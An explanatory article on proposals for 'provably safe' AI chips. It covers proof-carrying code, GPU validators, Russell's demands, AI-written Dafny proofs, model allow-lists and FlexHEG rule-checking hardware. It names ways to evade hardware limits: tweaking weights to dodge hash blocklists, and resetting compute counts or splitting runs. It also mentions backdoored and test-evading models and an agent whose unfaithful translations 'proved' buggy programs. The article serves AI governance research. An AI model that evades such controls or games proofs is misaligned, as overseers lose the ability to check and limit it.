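# Provably safe hardware for AI: what "safe GPU" proposals claim and what mathematical proof can show

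## Four different things a proof about AI could show

Provably safe hardware for AI is a proposed class of computer chips that would run an AI program only if a mathematical proof, or a certificate based on one, showed that the program was safe. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, set out the idea in full in *Provably safe systems* (2023). *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) dates that proposal to September 2023 and a larger group's broader approach, "guaranteed safe AI", to May 2024. Critics doubt that anyone could ever produce the required proof.

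*Share AI Safety Ideas* (ank, 2025), a thread for unorthodox proposals that a pseudonymous poster opened that February on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, proposed that people build AI agents only if they could prove them safe mathematically and at least half of humanity had voted to allow them. In a discussion on the same forum that spring, a participant proposed moving every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs, into data centres controlled by international scientists. The scientists would make only AI models that they had proved safe, the proofs would also cover the chips, and users would receive only the output.

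A respondent objected that nobody can prove an AI system is not malign, and that research that appears to do so shows something else. The respondent also argued that a matrix multiplication is the same operation whether or not it serves an AI system, so the owner of a chip that anyone may rent has no way to know what the customer is doing. The proposer answered that a trained language model is a static file, which does nothing until a GPU runs it, and that each chip could become a sealed unit with an approved model inside, able to output only text and images. The respondent thought this was confused, and the exchange ended without either of them defining "safe" or "malign".

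Proofs about AI come in several kinds, and people on both sides of the debate confuse them. Telling them apart requires a few terms.

### Chips, weights and matrix multiplication

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first made GPUs to draw pictures on screens, but people now use the name loosely for any comparable AI chip. *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by a writer at OpenAI on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes the GPU as the physical object that holds a model's weights and makes them available when a user types a question. Each GPU has a fixed amount of memory, so a system like ChatGPT needs many of them. Its operators assemble them in groups of eight and join the groups into a kind of supercomputer.

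Weights are the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. Programmers write a training procedure to set the weights instead of choosing each one themselves. The procedure feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. After training, the weights stay fixed. The file that stores them is a very long list of numbers, with no statement of purpose.

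To use the weights, a GPU multiplies tables of numbers. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, 4 and 5, and a table of weights with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The chip multiplies each number in a row by the matching input and adds the results, which gives the outputs 2×4 + 0×5 = 8 and 1×4 + 3×5 = 19. This is a matrix multiplication, and a drawing program performs the same one when it stretches a picture and moves the point (4, 5) to (8, 19). A real model is much larger and has simple non-linear steps between the multiplications. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a typical language model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, so a single pass through the model takes 200 or more multiplications in sequence.

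### What a formal proof covers

A specification is an exact, machine-readable statement of what a system must or must not do. A formal proof is a finite sequence of symbolic statements, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. Formal verification uses such a proof to show that a mathematical model of a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, engineers routinely used automatic provers to check chip designs and critical software by 2000.

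Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 symbols. Checking any one of them only requires reading its 1,000 symbols. The program that does this, called a proof checker, can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

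This asymmetry makes proof attractive as a defence against a clever adversary. If the checker is sound, it will not accept a proof of a false theorem, whether the proof comes from a student, a company with something to sell, or an AI system that nobody trusts. People who rely on the result need not trust the proof's author, but they still have to trust the checker, the machine it runs on, the axioms and the specification.

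A sorting program is a small example. Its specification might be that, for every finite list of whole numbers a user enters, each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. The program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into the output just before the first larger number already there, or at the end if there is none.

The proof goes by induction. An empty result is in order. Suppose the result so far is in order and the next number is x. Since x goes just before the first larger number, everything before x is no larger than x. Everything after x is larger, because the result was already in order. So the result is still in order once x is inserted. Repeating this step sorts any list, whatever its length or numbers. These few lines of reasoning cover infinitely many cases, nearly all of which no computer will ever process.

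A second program that discards the user's list and returns an empty one also meets the specification, because an empty list has no two neighbours out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing as many times as before. No proof checker could have caught this omission, because the error is a mismatch between what the author wrote and what the author wanted.

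The proof also doesn't cover hardware failures or how people use the program. It applies to a mathematical model in which the power never fails and memory keeps what the program stores there. On a real machine, a power failure halfway through the sort or a faulty memory cell that changes a number can leave the list unordered. The theorem is equally true whether a charity sorts its donors by postcode or a swindler sorts the same people by age to find the easiest victims.

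### Proof, testing and statistical evidence

Most of what people know about software's reliability comes from testing, but a proof can cover inputs that testing would never reach. The sorting program, for example, could be given any of 2^320 (about 2 × 10^96) different lists of ten 32-bit numbers. A tester who had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10^26 by now.

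Suppose someone has tampered with the program so that it scrambles the output whenever the first number on the list is 1,836,311,903. A random list starts with that number about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million random tests would have roughly a one in 4,300 chance of exposing the tampering. Anyone who tries to prove that the altered program sorts correctly will get stuck at the altered line, because a sound system of rules can't prove a false statement.

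A run of clean tests can give a definite statistical bound on how often a program fails, though a weaker one than a proof gives. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A million tests without a failure therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the program fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. The tampered program satisfies this bound easily. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test inputs, and a person who knows the secret number does not choose inputs at random.

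The tampered program is a simplified version of a "malign" AI system, meaning one that would act to harm or deceive people, possibly only in circumstances its testers never saw. The program behaves perfectly under test and does harm only when it receives an input that the tests are very unlikely to contain.

Testing can catch errors that a proof misses, however, because tests run on the real machine, including its memory and power supply, and people look at the output. The program that always returns an empty list had a valid proof, but running it once would have revealed the problem.

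### The four claims

When people speak of "provably safe" AI hardware, they may have any of four statements in mind:

1. The chip claim: this chip matches its design and behaves as the design prescribes.
2. The computation claim: this chip ran this computation, with these weights and this input, and produced this output.
3. The property claim: this trained model has a certain property *P* on every input in a certain set *S*.
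4. The conduct claim: this model is not malign.

The computation and property claims have a simple mathematical form. If *f* is the function that the model's weights define, the computation claim is that *y* = *f*(*x*) for a particular input *x* and output *y*, and that this chip did the computation. The property claim is that *P* holds of *x* and *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*. The chip claim has a similar form, with the chip's design in place of the model, but someone must also establish that the chip in the data centre matches the design. The conduct claim has no agreed formula.

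Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices and answer "approve" or "hold". Company policy requires a human signature on anything above $10,000. Someone deliberately trained the model so that its weights make it approve forged invoices from one supplier if each is for less than $10,000.

Engineers might prove the chip claim, that the chip carries out every multiplication exactly as its designers intended. This proof would not help against the fraud, because a correct chip runs fraudulent weights as accurately as legitimate ones. The proof does not show which weights the company loaded.

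A proof of the computation claim would settle that. It could show that on Tuesday the chip applied these weights to invoice number 4,417 and that the output was "approve". An auditor could then conclude that no employee had swapped the model or altered the answer afterwards. But the invoice was forged, and the proof would still hold because the chip calculated the model's output correctly. The proof also covers only this invoice, so it doesn't show how the model would treat the next one.

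The property claim is broader. Let *S* contain every invoice above $10,000 in the company's digital format, and let *P* be the property that the model answers "hold". A proof would cover every such invoice, including those not yet written, which no amount of testing could do. The proof would be useful to the company, but the fraud would continue through invoices of $9,900, because those lie outside *S*.

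The property "the model never approves a forged invoice" cannot be stated using only the numbers that go into and come out of the model, because whether an invoice is forged depends on whether the supplier delivered the goods to the warehouse. An honest invoice and a forged one can agree in every digit, in which case the model receives the same input and gives the same output for both. A specification that distinguished them would also have to describe the warehouse. The conduct claim is broader still, since it covers whatever else the model might do if the company later let it send e-mail or negotiate with suppliers.

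Some specifications are much harder to write than others. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They treat "don't drive humanity extinct" as a complex requirement and recommend starting with easier, better-specified problems. Yet they also hope for proofs that an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities at least as broad as a human's, "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". Those properties fall under the conduct claim, or close to it, while the credentials rule concerns how one well-defined piece of software behaves.

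A proof that the model holds every invoice above $10,000 is a theorem about the function *f*. If the chip is faulty, or if someone has secretly replaced the weights, the machine may approve an invoice for $50,000 even though the theorem is still true. Applying the property claim to the machine's actual output therefore also requires evidence for the chip claim and the computation claim.

In the forum exchange, the sealed unit that emits only text and images falls under the chip claim, but the proposal used "safe AI" to mean something like the conduct claim. The observation that a model is a static file is about the weights before any chip runs them, when there is no conduct to judge. The respondent's denial that anyone can prove an AI system benign applies only to the conduct claim. Even if it is correct, people can still prove a great deal about chips, computations and properties. The objection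 about matrix multiplication doesn't exactly fit any of the four claims. It concerns a chip owner who sees only the arithmetic and has to work out what it is for, whereas the computation claim involves a customer who declares a program and offers evidence that the chip ran it.

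## Chips that refuse to run a program without a safety proof

Machines that require a proof before they run a program date from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) of Carnegie Mellon University described a method they called proof-carrying code, which lets a computer accept a program from an untrusted source. They were concerned with the kernel, the core of an operating system, which can read and change everything in the computer's memory. Some small programs run much faster inside the kernel than outside it, but a faulty or hostile one could do great damage there.

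### Proof-carrying code, step by step

The method has four steps:

1. The host, in this case the kernel, publishes a safety policy in formal language.
2. The producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The host works out from the program what the proof has to establish, and checks that it does.
4. If the proof passes, the host runs the program at full speed, with no further checks.

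Necula and Lee give the example of a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each user's program. Each entry consists of a tag and a data word. The kernel always gives the user's code the address of its entry, *a*. The policy lets the code read the tag at *a* and the data word at *a* + 8, and lets it overwrite the data word only if the tag is not zero.

Suppose a user submits this program:

1. Read the tag at *a*.
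2. If the tag is zero, go to instruction 4.
3. Write a new value at *a* + 8.
4. Stop.

The host works backwards from the end of the program, collecting the conditions under which each instruction is safe. Stopping is always safe. Instruction 3 is safe if the program may write at *a* + 8. Because of instruction 2, the program needs that permission only when the tag is not zero. Instruction 1 is safe if the program may read at *a*. So the whole program is safe if it may read at *a* and, whenever the tag there is not zero, may write at *a* + 8. The policy grants both permissions, so the proof takes a line or two. If the user deletes instruction 2, the program needs permission to write at *a* + 8 whatever the tag is. The policy does not grant that, so the user has no proof to send and the host rejects the program.

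Since the host derives the condition from the code it received, nobody can attach the proof of a harmless program to a harmful one. Altering the code in transit usually changes the condition too, and the alteration goes undetected only if the program still obeys the policy. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the host also needs no cryptography or outside authority. Unlike a digital signature, which identifies who wrote the program, the proof establishes something about what the program does.

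Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, which inspect each message arriving from a network and decide whether a program should receive it. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those made safe by the other methods the researchers tested. Their software generated all the proofs automatically, but the filters had no loops, and they said that automating proofs in general was one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

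The first system's policy only limited which memory addresses a program could read, write and execute, according to Appel and Felten (2001). Another early policy was type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another, such as a number as a memory address. Necula and Lee also suggested limits on a program's use of resources. All of these policies concern what a program does to the computer that runs it, so a packet filter can satisfy every one of them and still discard the wrong messages.

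### A working check on GPU programs

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, built a comparable check for a GPU. They wanted customers who distrust one another to be able to share a chip, without having to trust the operating system or the chip's driver either. Before a program runs on the GPU, Honeycomb's validator reads its machine code and checks three things:

- The program never reads a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, before it has put something there.
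- Every read and write stays within a region of memory where the program has permission for it.
- The program jumps only to valid instructions, so it cannot run code that the validator has not seen.

One example program fills a stretch of memory with a single value. The GPU runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number. Thread *t* of block *g* writes at the address *base* + 4 × (256*g* + *t*). Since *g* is at most 127 and *t* at most 255, the last write begins 131,068 bytes after *base*. The validator can therefore determine, without running the program, that all 32,768 writes stay in bounds if *base* is far enough from the end of the region. The developer supplies this condition on *base*, and Honeycomb confirms it each time the program starts.

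Mai and colleagues ran 23 applications this way. Each GPU program took at most about 30 milliseconds to validate. Validating all the programs needed to train a language model with 124 million weights took 162 milliseconds, and this happens only once, when the application loads. The training itself ran as fast as before, and BERT, an older language model, ran 2 per cent slower. Across all the applications, the change in speed ranged from an 11 per cent gain, which came from a simpler driver, to a 27 per cent loss.

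The validator cannot determine how large a number fetched from memory will be. If a program uses such a number to decide where to write, the developer must add a check that runs every time. The training application needed 44 of these checks for 7,202 memory instructions, and BERT needed none.

In Honeycomb, the host does the analysis itself, so it is not proof-carrying code in the strict sense. This limits how sophisticated the analysis can be. Mai and colleagues left out a general theorem prover because everyone would have to trust it. Z3, a widely used prover, has about 525,000 lines of code, while their validator has about 12,000. Proof-carrying code avoids this trade-off because the producer can use any prover and the host has to trust only the checker.

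Mai and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use, attacks that only block service, or physical interference with the GPU's own memory. It also does not cover the content of a model's answers. Matrix multiplications are among the easiest programs to validate because they access memory in a very regular pattern, and the model's weights are only data that they read. The invoice model trained to approve one supplier's forgeries would pass, as would a model without that training, because both run the same programs with different weights.

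### From memory safety to AI safety

Tegmark and Omohundro use the mechanism of proof-carrying code to enforce a far more ambitious policy. They define a "provably compliant system" as hardware, software or a social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. Their examples of provably compliant hardware include a lock that opens only with the right key, an aeroplane that won't fly into buildings, and a GPU that runs only programs that come with a proof.

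A provable contract governs what such a device may do. Secure hardware checks that the contract's conditions are met before the device acts. The evidence may be a proof about the program, a digital signature, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. A provable meta-contract governs how people create and change other contracts. For example, a GPU's contract might require a proof that a program cannot copy itself to another machine, and the meta-contract might require a two-thirds vote of an international body to relax that rule.

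Under the proposal, chip factories would not sell GPUs without these checks, and the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to enforce them. Riskier programs would need to meet stricter specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

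The sealed unit in the forum exchange contained a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro instead expect that powerful programs with proofs "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then have a language model write them as ordinary code or have another AI system extract that code from a trained network.

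Tegmark and Omohundro expect this code to run as efficiently as the network. Training improves a network through small changes to its weights, and no comparable method exists for ordinary programs, but this advantage matters only while the network is learning. Once it has found a good algorithm, they argue, conventional software can carry it out equally well. Their evidence is thin, because the measured case they cite is low-dimensional interpolation (estimating values between known points), which is very different from conversation or translation. They also concede that a system might need to be an artificial general intelligence to express all its own knowledge as code, and that some researchers think safety work would come too late by then.

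Training is another difficulty, because discovering an algorithm with a neural network requires running an unproved network on GPUs that are supposed to refuse unproved programs. The rules could require less of a training program, such as a proof that it uses only its own memory and sends its results only to a checker. Honeycomb shows that the memory part is practical, since its validator accepted a real training run. But such a proof leaves open what people should conclude about the trained network.

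### Russell's narrower demand

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum that December, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that regulation should require developers to demonstrate rigorously that their systems are safe before releasing them. He considers "safe" too general and ill-defined to be the requirement itself. At a minimum, he would ask for proofs that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things: replicate itself, break into other computers, divulge classified information relevant to national security, or defame real people.

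A system that crossed one of these lines would have to come off the market. Copies of open-source systems would need to register themselves and contain code that lets a regulator shut them down. Russell also mentions a hardware-based proposal for preventing the accidental or deliberate deployment of unsafe AI. Tegmark and Omohundro say he makes a strong case for proof-carrying code.

Some of the behaviours on Russell's list are easier to specify than others. Self-replication and intrusion involve operations such as opening a network connection, which a computer can recognise and block, although a specification would still have to distinguish them from legitimate uses. Defamation is harder because it depends partly on whether a sentence is true, so a specification would need facts about the world, just as the invoice specification needed to describe the warehouse. Russell does not claim that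 his list is complete, and he calls the requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Russell has also explained why such proofs would be hard to obtain for today's systems. In July 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that the internals of large language models can be inspected but are largely impossible to understand (Russell, 2023, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). He cited research showing that a company training a network for a customer can plant an undetectable backdoor, so that a specially prepared input produces any output the company wants.

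Russell compares his proposal to the regulation of medicines, as do Tegmark and Omohundro. The comparison supports putting the burden of evidence on the developer, but it does not support a demand for mathematical proof. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which give statistical evidence about patients like those in the trial. They would never approve a drug if they required a proof that covered every possible patient.

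### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe from AI. They start from the completeness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which is a different result from his better-known incompleteness theorem. It concerns first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "every" and "some". A model of a set of axioms, in the logician's sense, is any structure in which all the axioms are true. The argument runs as follows:

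1. Any statement that is true in every model of the axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Even the largest computer has only a finite number of states.
3. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI system may well find the violation, and a malicious one will exploit it.
5. People therefore need technology for which a proof of safety exists.

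The first premise, Gödel's theorem, is correct, but the third does not follow from it alone. When a statement cannot be proved from the axioms, the theorem implies only that the statement is false in some structure that satisfies them, and that structure may not be the machine in question. For example, if the only axiom is that a lamp is either on or off, nobody can prove that the lamp is on, because a lamp that is off also satisfies the axiom. The actual lamp may still be on.

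A complete description of a finite machine closes this gap. We can list its starting state, add every state it can reach in one step under any possible input, and repeat until no new states appear, which must happen because the number of states is finite. If the list contains an unsafe state, the path to that state is a violation. Otherwise, the list is a proof of safety, because it includes the starting state, no step leads out of it and nothing on it is unsafe. This elementary argument therefore proves the third claim for a closed machine with a complete description, without relying on Gödel.

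The problem is the length of the proof. For example, a counter with states 0 to 7 starts at 0, adds 2 at each step and returns to 0 after 6. To prove that it never reaches 5, one can list the states it reaches (0, 2, 4 and 6) or argue that it starts at an even number and that adding 2 keeps it even. For a 64-bit counter of the same design, the list would have 2^63 entries, more than nine billion billion, but the argument about even numbers would stay the same length.

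Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee a short proof that avoids listing the machine's states. A GPU with 80 GB of memory stores 6.4 × 10^11 bits, so it has 2^(6.4 × 10^11) possible memory states. That number has about 193 billion digits, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. Nobody could store a proof that listed even a tiny fraction of those states. Complexity theory also gives a reason to think that some safe machines have no short proof of any kind. If every safe machine had a proof whose length grew only as a fixed power of the size of its description, then NP and PSPACE, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, would be the same.

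The fourth premise also has a weakness, since an attacker may be unable to find a violation that exists. Suppose a device opens only with a random 256-bit key, and its specification is that nobody can open it unless the owner has given them the key. An intruder might guess the key, so this property is false and cannot be proved. But each guess has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of success, and greater intelligence does not improve the odds if the key is truly random and the device leaks nothing about it. An engineer would instead prove a bound on the intruder's chances. Tegmark and Omohundro list methods for proving such bounds among the problems researchers still have to solve.

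The theorem also assumes that somebody has already written the safety property and described the machine. A real GPU, like the machine that ran the sorting program, can differ from its description. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem, and say that researchers still need a way to bound the errors that arise when a computation models a physical device.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, raises two objections in a passage that appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). A proof that rests on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. He also doubts that anyone could prove that a general AI system would keep to its original goal, except for an imaginary design that needed an infeasible amount of computing. The first objection matters little for chips, because new physics rarely changes predictions about how existing transistors behave,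 and simplifications in engineers' own models are a bigger risk. The second is more serious, and an existence theorem cannot resolve it.

Omohundro has replied to critics online that if a system guarantees a property, then a proof of that property exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits where practical. He says critics have mistaken this for the reverse claim, that formal methods can deliver any safety property people might want. He adds that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. On the difficulty of writing specifications, he answers that coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes and that many of them are simple, such as a ban on a program accessing memory outside its own area.

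His remark about accidents is a better argument than the one from Gödel. People who design a safe system usually have a reason to believe it is safe, and Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct. If a programmer can keep the whole argument in mind, there is a fair chance it can be turned into a proof of manageable length. The counter that adds 2 has a short proof because somebody designed it to be simple. Nobody chose a language model's individual weights with such an argument in mind, which helps explain the decision to replace networks with ordinary code.

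### The bet that AI would find the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they thought that machine learning already outperformed people at the first step for many tasks, including translation, although the algorithm it discovered was hidden in the model's weights. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Writing the code and proving it correct were the hard steps. Experts had produced a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, with proofs of its properties, but only with "gargantuan effort".

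They bet that AI would soon do this work quickly and on a large scale. They pointed out that one AI system had proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in MetaMath in 2020, and that another had proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. They also expected language models to divide long proofs into shorter ones. If a search for a proof of length *n* has to consider 2^*n* candidates, a proof of length 40 requires about 1.1 trillion, but two proofs of length 20 together require only about 2.1 million. They answered the objection that no human could understand proofs about such complex systems by arguing that no human would need to, as long as people understood the specification and the checker.

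Three years later, the expectation that proofs can be found looks much stronger. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that AI coding agents are unexpectedly good at writing code and proofs in languages designed for verification, and have greatly reduced the effort such proofs take. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, then tested whether agents could apply the same methods to Python, an ordinary programming language with no built-in support for proofs.

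The test used 206 short programs, half correct and half with a bug. An agent translated each program and its intended property into Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier, and then tried to prove the program correct or incorrect. The system reached a verdict on 128 programs, and 92 per cent of those verdicts were correct. Less capable models did much worse, and Lahiri suggests that the ability may not have existed even a year earlier.

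Lahiri also tried letting an agent handle both the translation and the proof without restrictions. This agent "proved" 98 per cent of the correct programs and 98 per cent of the buggy ones. If Dafny's verifier is sound, the proofs were valid, but the theorems did not faithfully describe the original programs. The main system avoided most of these errors by translating in stages and hiding the goal from the agent during translation.

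Most of the remaining wrong verdicts came from incorrect preconditions, the parts of a specification that state which inputs a program has to handle. One of Lahiri's examples is a function that should add 1 to every number in a list and return the average. A buggy version adds 1 to the total instead, so for a list of two zeros it returns 1/2 rather than 1. An agent that wrongly assumed every list contained exactly one number could prove the buggy version correct, because adding 1 to the total of such a list is the same as adding 1 to its only number.

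Proof has advanced the most of the four steps, and code writing has advanced with it. AI systems now draft specifications too, but a proof checker cannot catch mistakes in a specification, as the sorting program showed, so Tegmark and Omohundro still need people for that step. The evidence on code also comes from programs far simpler than the ones they want; the longest in Lahiri's test had 29 lines. All the programs in that test were ordinary code from the start, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone can turn a capable neural network into verified software.

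A GPU that used Lahiri's Dafny system to decide which programs to run would have refused 30 per cent of the correct ones, because the system proved only 70 per cent of them. As Lahiri notes, failure to find a proof does not show that a program has a bug. The GPU would also have run some buggy programs, since about 6 per cent of those the system marked as correct had bugs.

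## Chips that enforce approved lists, licences and limits

A chip could also enforce rules that require no proof of safety. It could check which model it is about to run, whether its owner has a permit, or how much computing a project has used. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, these simpler checks would work on today's neural networks.

### Lists of banned and permitted models

The participant in the forum exchange who wanted sealed GPUs also proposed a simpler plan. Manufacturers would put a regularly updated list of banned models in each GPU's firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. If dangerous models became too numerous to list, GPUs would run only models on a permitted list. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, or an international agency would approve models much as Apple approves apps, and Nvidia might charge the providers of paid models a commission of 15 to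 30 per cent. After a deadline, GPUs without these controls would stop working.

The participant did not explain how a GPU would recognise a model. The obvious method is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file to serve as its fingerprint. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint under a good modern hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. A banned list is therefore very easy to evade, because slightly altering one weight leaves the model's answers practically the same but gives it a fingerprint that isn't on the list. A permitted list is much stricter, because the GPU would refuse the altered model.

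The respondent objected that people have usually found ways around blacklists of software and websites. A more basic objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe, even after its release, so whoever compiles the list has no reliable test. The proposer answered that antivirus programs also rely on lists and rules of thumb, and that some protection is better than none. This is a reasonable defence of a banned list as an obstacle to careless criminals, but it does not support the proposer's claim that the full plan would make AI "100% safe".

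### Safety certificates modelled on HTTPS

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post, proposes that a GPU refuse to load a model's weights unless the model has a safety certificate. The proposal addresses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the monitoring and filters that companies put around their own systems. The post compares the scheme to HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted web connections, in which a website presents a certificate from an authority that browsers trust. A model's certificate could contain a fingerprint of its weights and the authority's digital signature, and the GPU would check both before loading the file.

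The post doesn't specify who the authority would be. Its author also admits that reliably determining whether a model is safe is a core open problem. As a substitute, the certificate could attest that the model is the original version its developer released. GPUs would then refuse to run versions that someone had fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) to remove the safeguards. This would help only if the original had decent safeguards, which the author assumes is generally true.

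It would also block harmless versions made by researchers and hobbyists. The author therefore suggests requiring certificates only for very capable models, such as those at or above ASL-3, one of the risk levels the AI company Anthropic assigns to its models. Somebody would still have to measure each model's capabilities before the GPU could apply this rule.

The comparison with HTTPS fits the substitute better than the original idea. An ordinary HTTPS certificate shows that whoever runs a website controls its web address. A fraudulent shop can get a valid certificate for its own address and collect customers' card numbers over an encrypted connection. Likewise, a certificate that a model is the developer's original would show where the model came from, but not whether it is safe.

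The author would put the check in CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's GPUs. A commenter on the post recommended building it into the chip instead, as Apple does to stop its devices from running software it has not signed. The author has built a proof of concept using the security features of AMD processors. The author considers the economic incentives a bigger obstacle than the engineering, because Nvidia would be restricting what its customers could do with its products.

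### FlexHEG: a rule-checking processor beside each chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let people choose a chip's rules after it had been sold. Their main purpose is to let countries that distrust one another verify and enforce agreements about AI. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, outlined the idea. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a design in an interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out more of the engineering for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

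The proposers think such chips could enforce rules of these kinds:

- a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, or on the amount of training data
- a ban on certain training data, network designs or training methods
- a requirement for a current licence to run computations of a certain size
- compulsory tests of a model during large training runs
- encryption of a model's weights so that only approved chips can run it

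Petrie and Aarne expect that counting operations and linked chips will be fairly straightforward once the system has an accurate record of the computation. Checking whether developers are using a particular training method or ran a test properly would take more research. The preferred way to get the record is for developers to declare each operation as it happens, while the hardware checks samples.

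A small computer called the guarantee processor would apply the rules. Its design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it for hidden functions. The processor could be far slower than the AI chip beside it. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would be enough to recalculate samples of the AI chip's work.

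The guarantee processor must be able to monitor the chip and stop it. In the preferred design, it controls an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions into the chip. The interlock can block or encrypt this traffic even if the chip's internal workings can't be trusted. It also shows how data moves between chips, which matters because a single chip in a huge training run may appear to be doing only standard matrix multiplications.

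Manufacturers could build the interlock into the AI chip or its memory. Outsiders could more easily put it in the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the data centre, since they can replace that card without redesigning the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between neighbouring chips would take about 3 per cent of the computing power of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, and that encrypting all traffic to and from its memory would take about 11 per cent.

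A secure enclosure would stop the owner from cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects a break-in with sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when a drill breaks it. It then destroys the chip before the intruder can disable the rules, which it could do by triggering antifuses, tiny switches inside the chip that close permanently. The enclosure must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and it is uncertain whether it could withstand an attack by a government laboratory.

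### One rule from request to refusal

Suppose the rule is that no training run may exceed 100 operations without a special licence. A real limit might be 10^26, but small numbers make the bookkeeping easier to follow. A company asks to train a model on three chips, A, B and C. The chips first form an encrypted cluster:

1. The company declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send to. It can use a stored table or ask an outside authority, which may refuse permission.
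3. It creates a random session key, encrypts it with those public keys and sends it to the chips.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows. Other chips cannot read that data.

The chips restart with empty memories, and each guarantee processor begins a log of operations. Whenever a chip sends data, it also sends its log. The recipient adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for those already listed.

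Chip A performs 60 operations and sends the result to B with the entry "A: 60". B has done 30 operations, so its log now totals 90. B sends its result and log back to A, which has done 65 operations by then. A's log becomes "A: 65, B: 30", a total of 95. If the chips had passed along only a single running total, A would have added B's 90 to its 65 and got 155, counting its first 60 operations twice.

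Now C, which has done 10 operations, sends a result to A. Combining it with A's work would bring the total to 105. A's guarantee processor finds no licence that allows more than 100 operations, so the interlock blocks the data from C. The chip is undamaged, and nobody has to report anything to a regulator. On a real cluster with a million chips, each log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

The company might try to evade the limit by saving the partly trained model and bringing it back later as "training data", with the count reset to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an auditor to inspect large amounts of incoming data, or delaying it. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, they estimate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations this way.

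Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also get around the limit by training several networks separately, each below the limit, and sending each question to the network that handles it best. They call this a mixture of experts. In most language models described that way, however, the experts are parts of one network and exchange data constantly, so the interlocks would count them together. Petrie and colleagues expect that the limit would still restrict how capable each separate network could become. They also assume that the most dangerous systems use the most computing, and warn that better algorithms will probably reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

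### Expiring permits, shut-off and location checks

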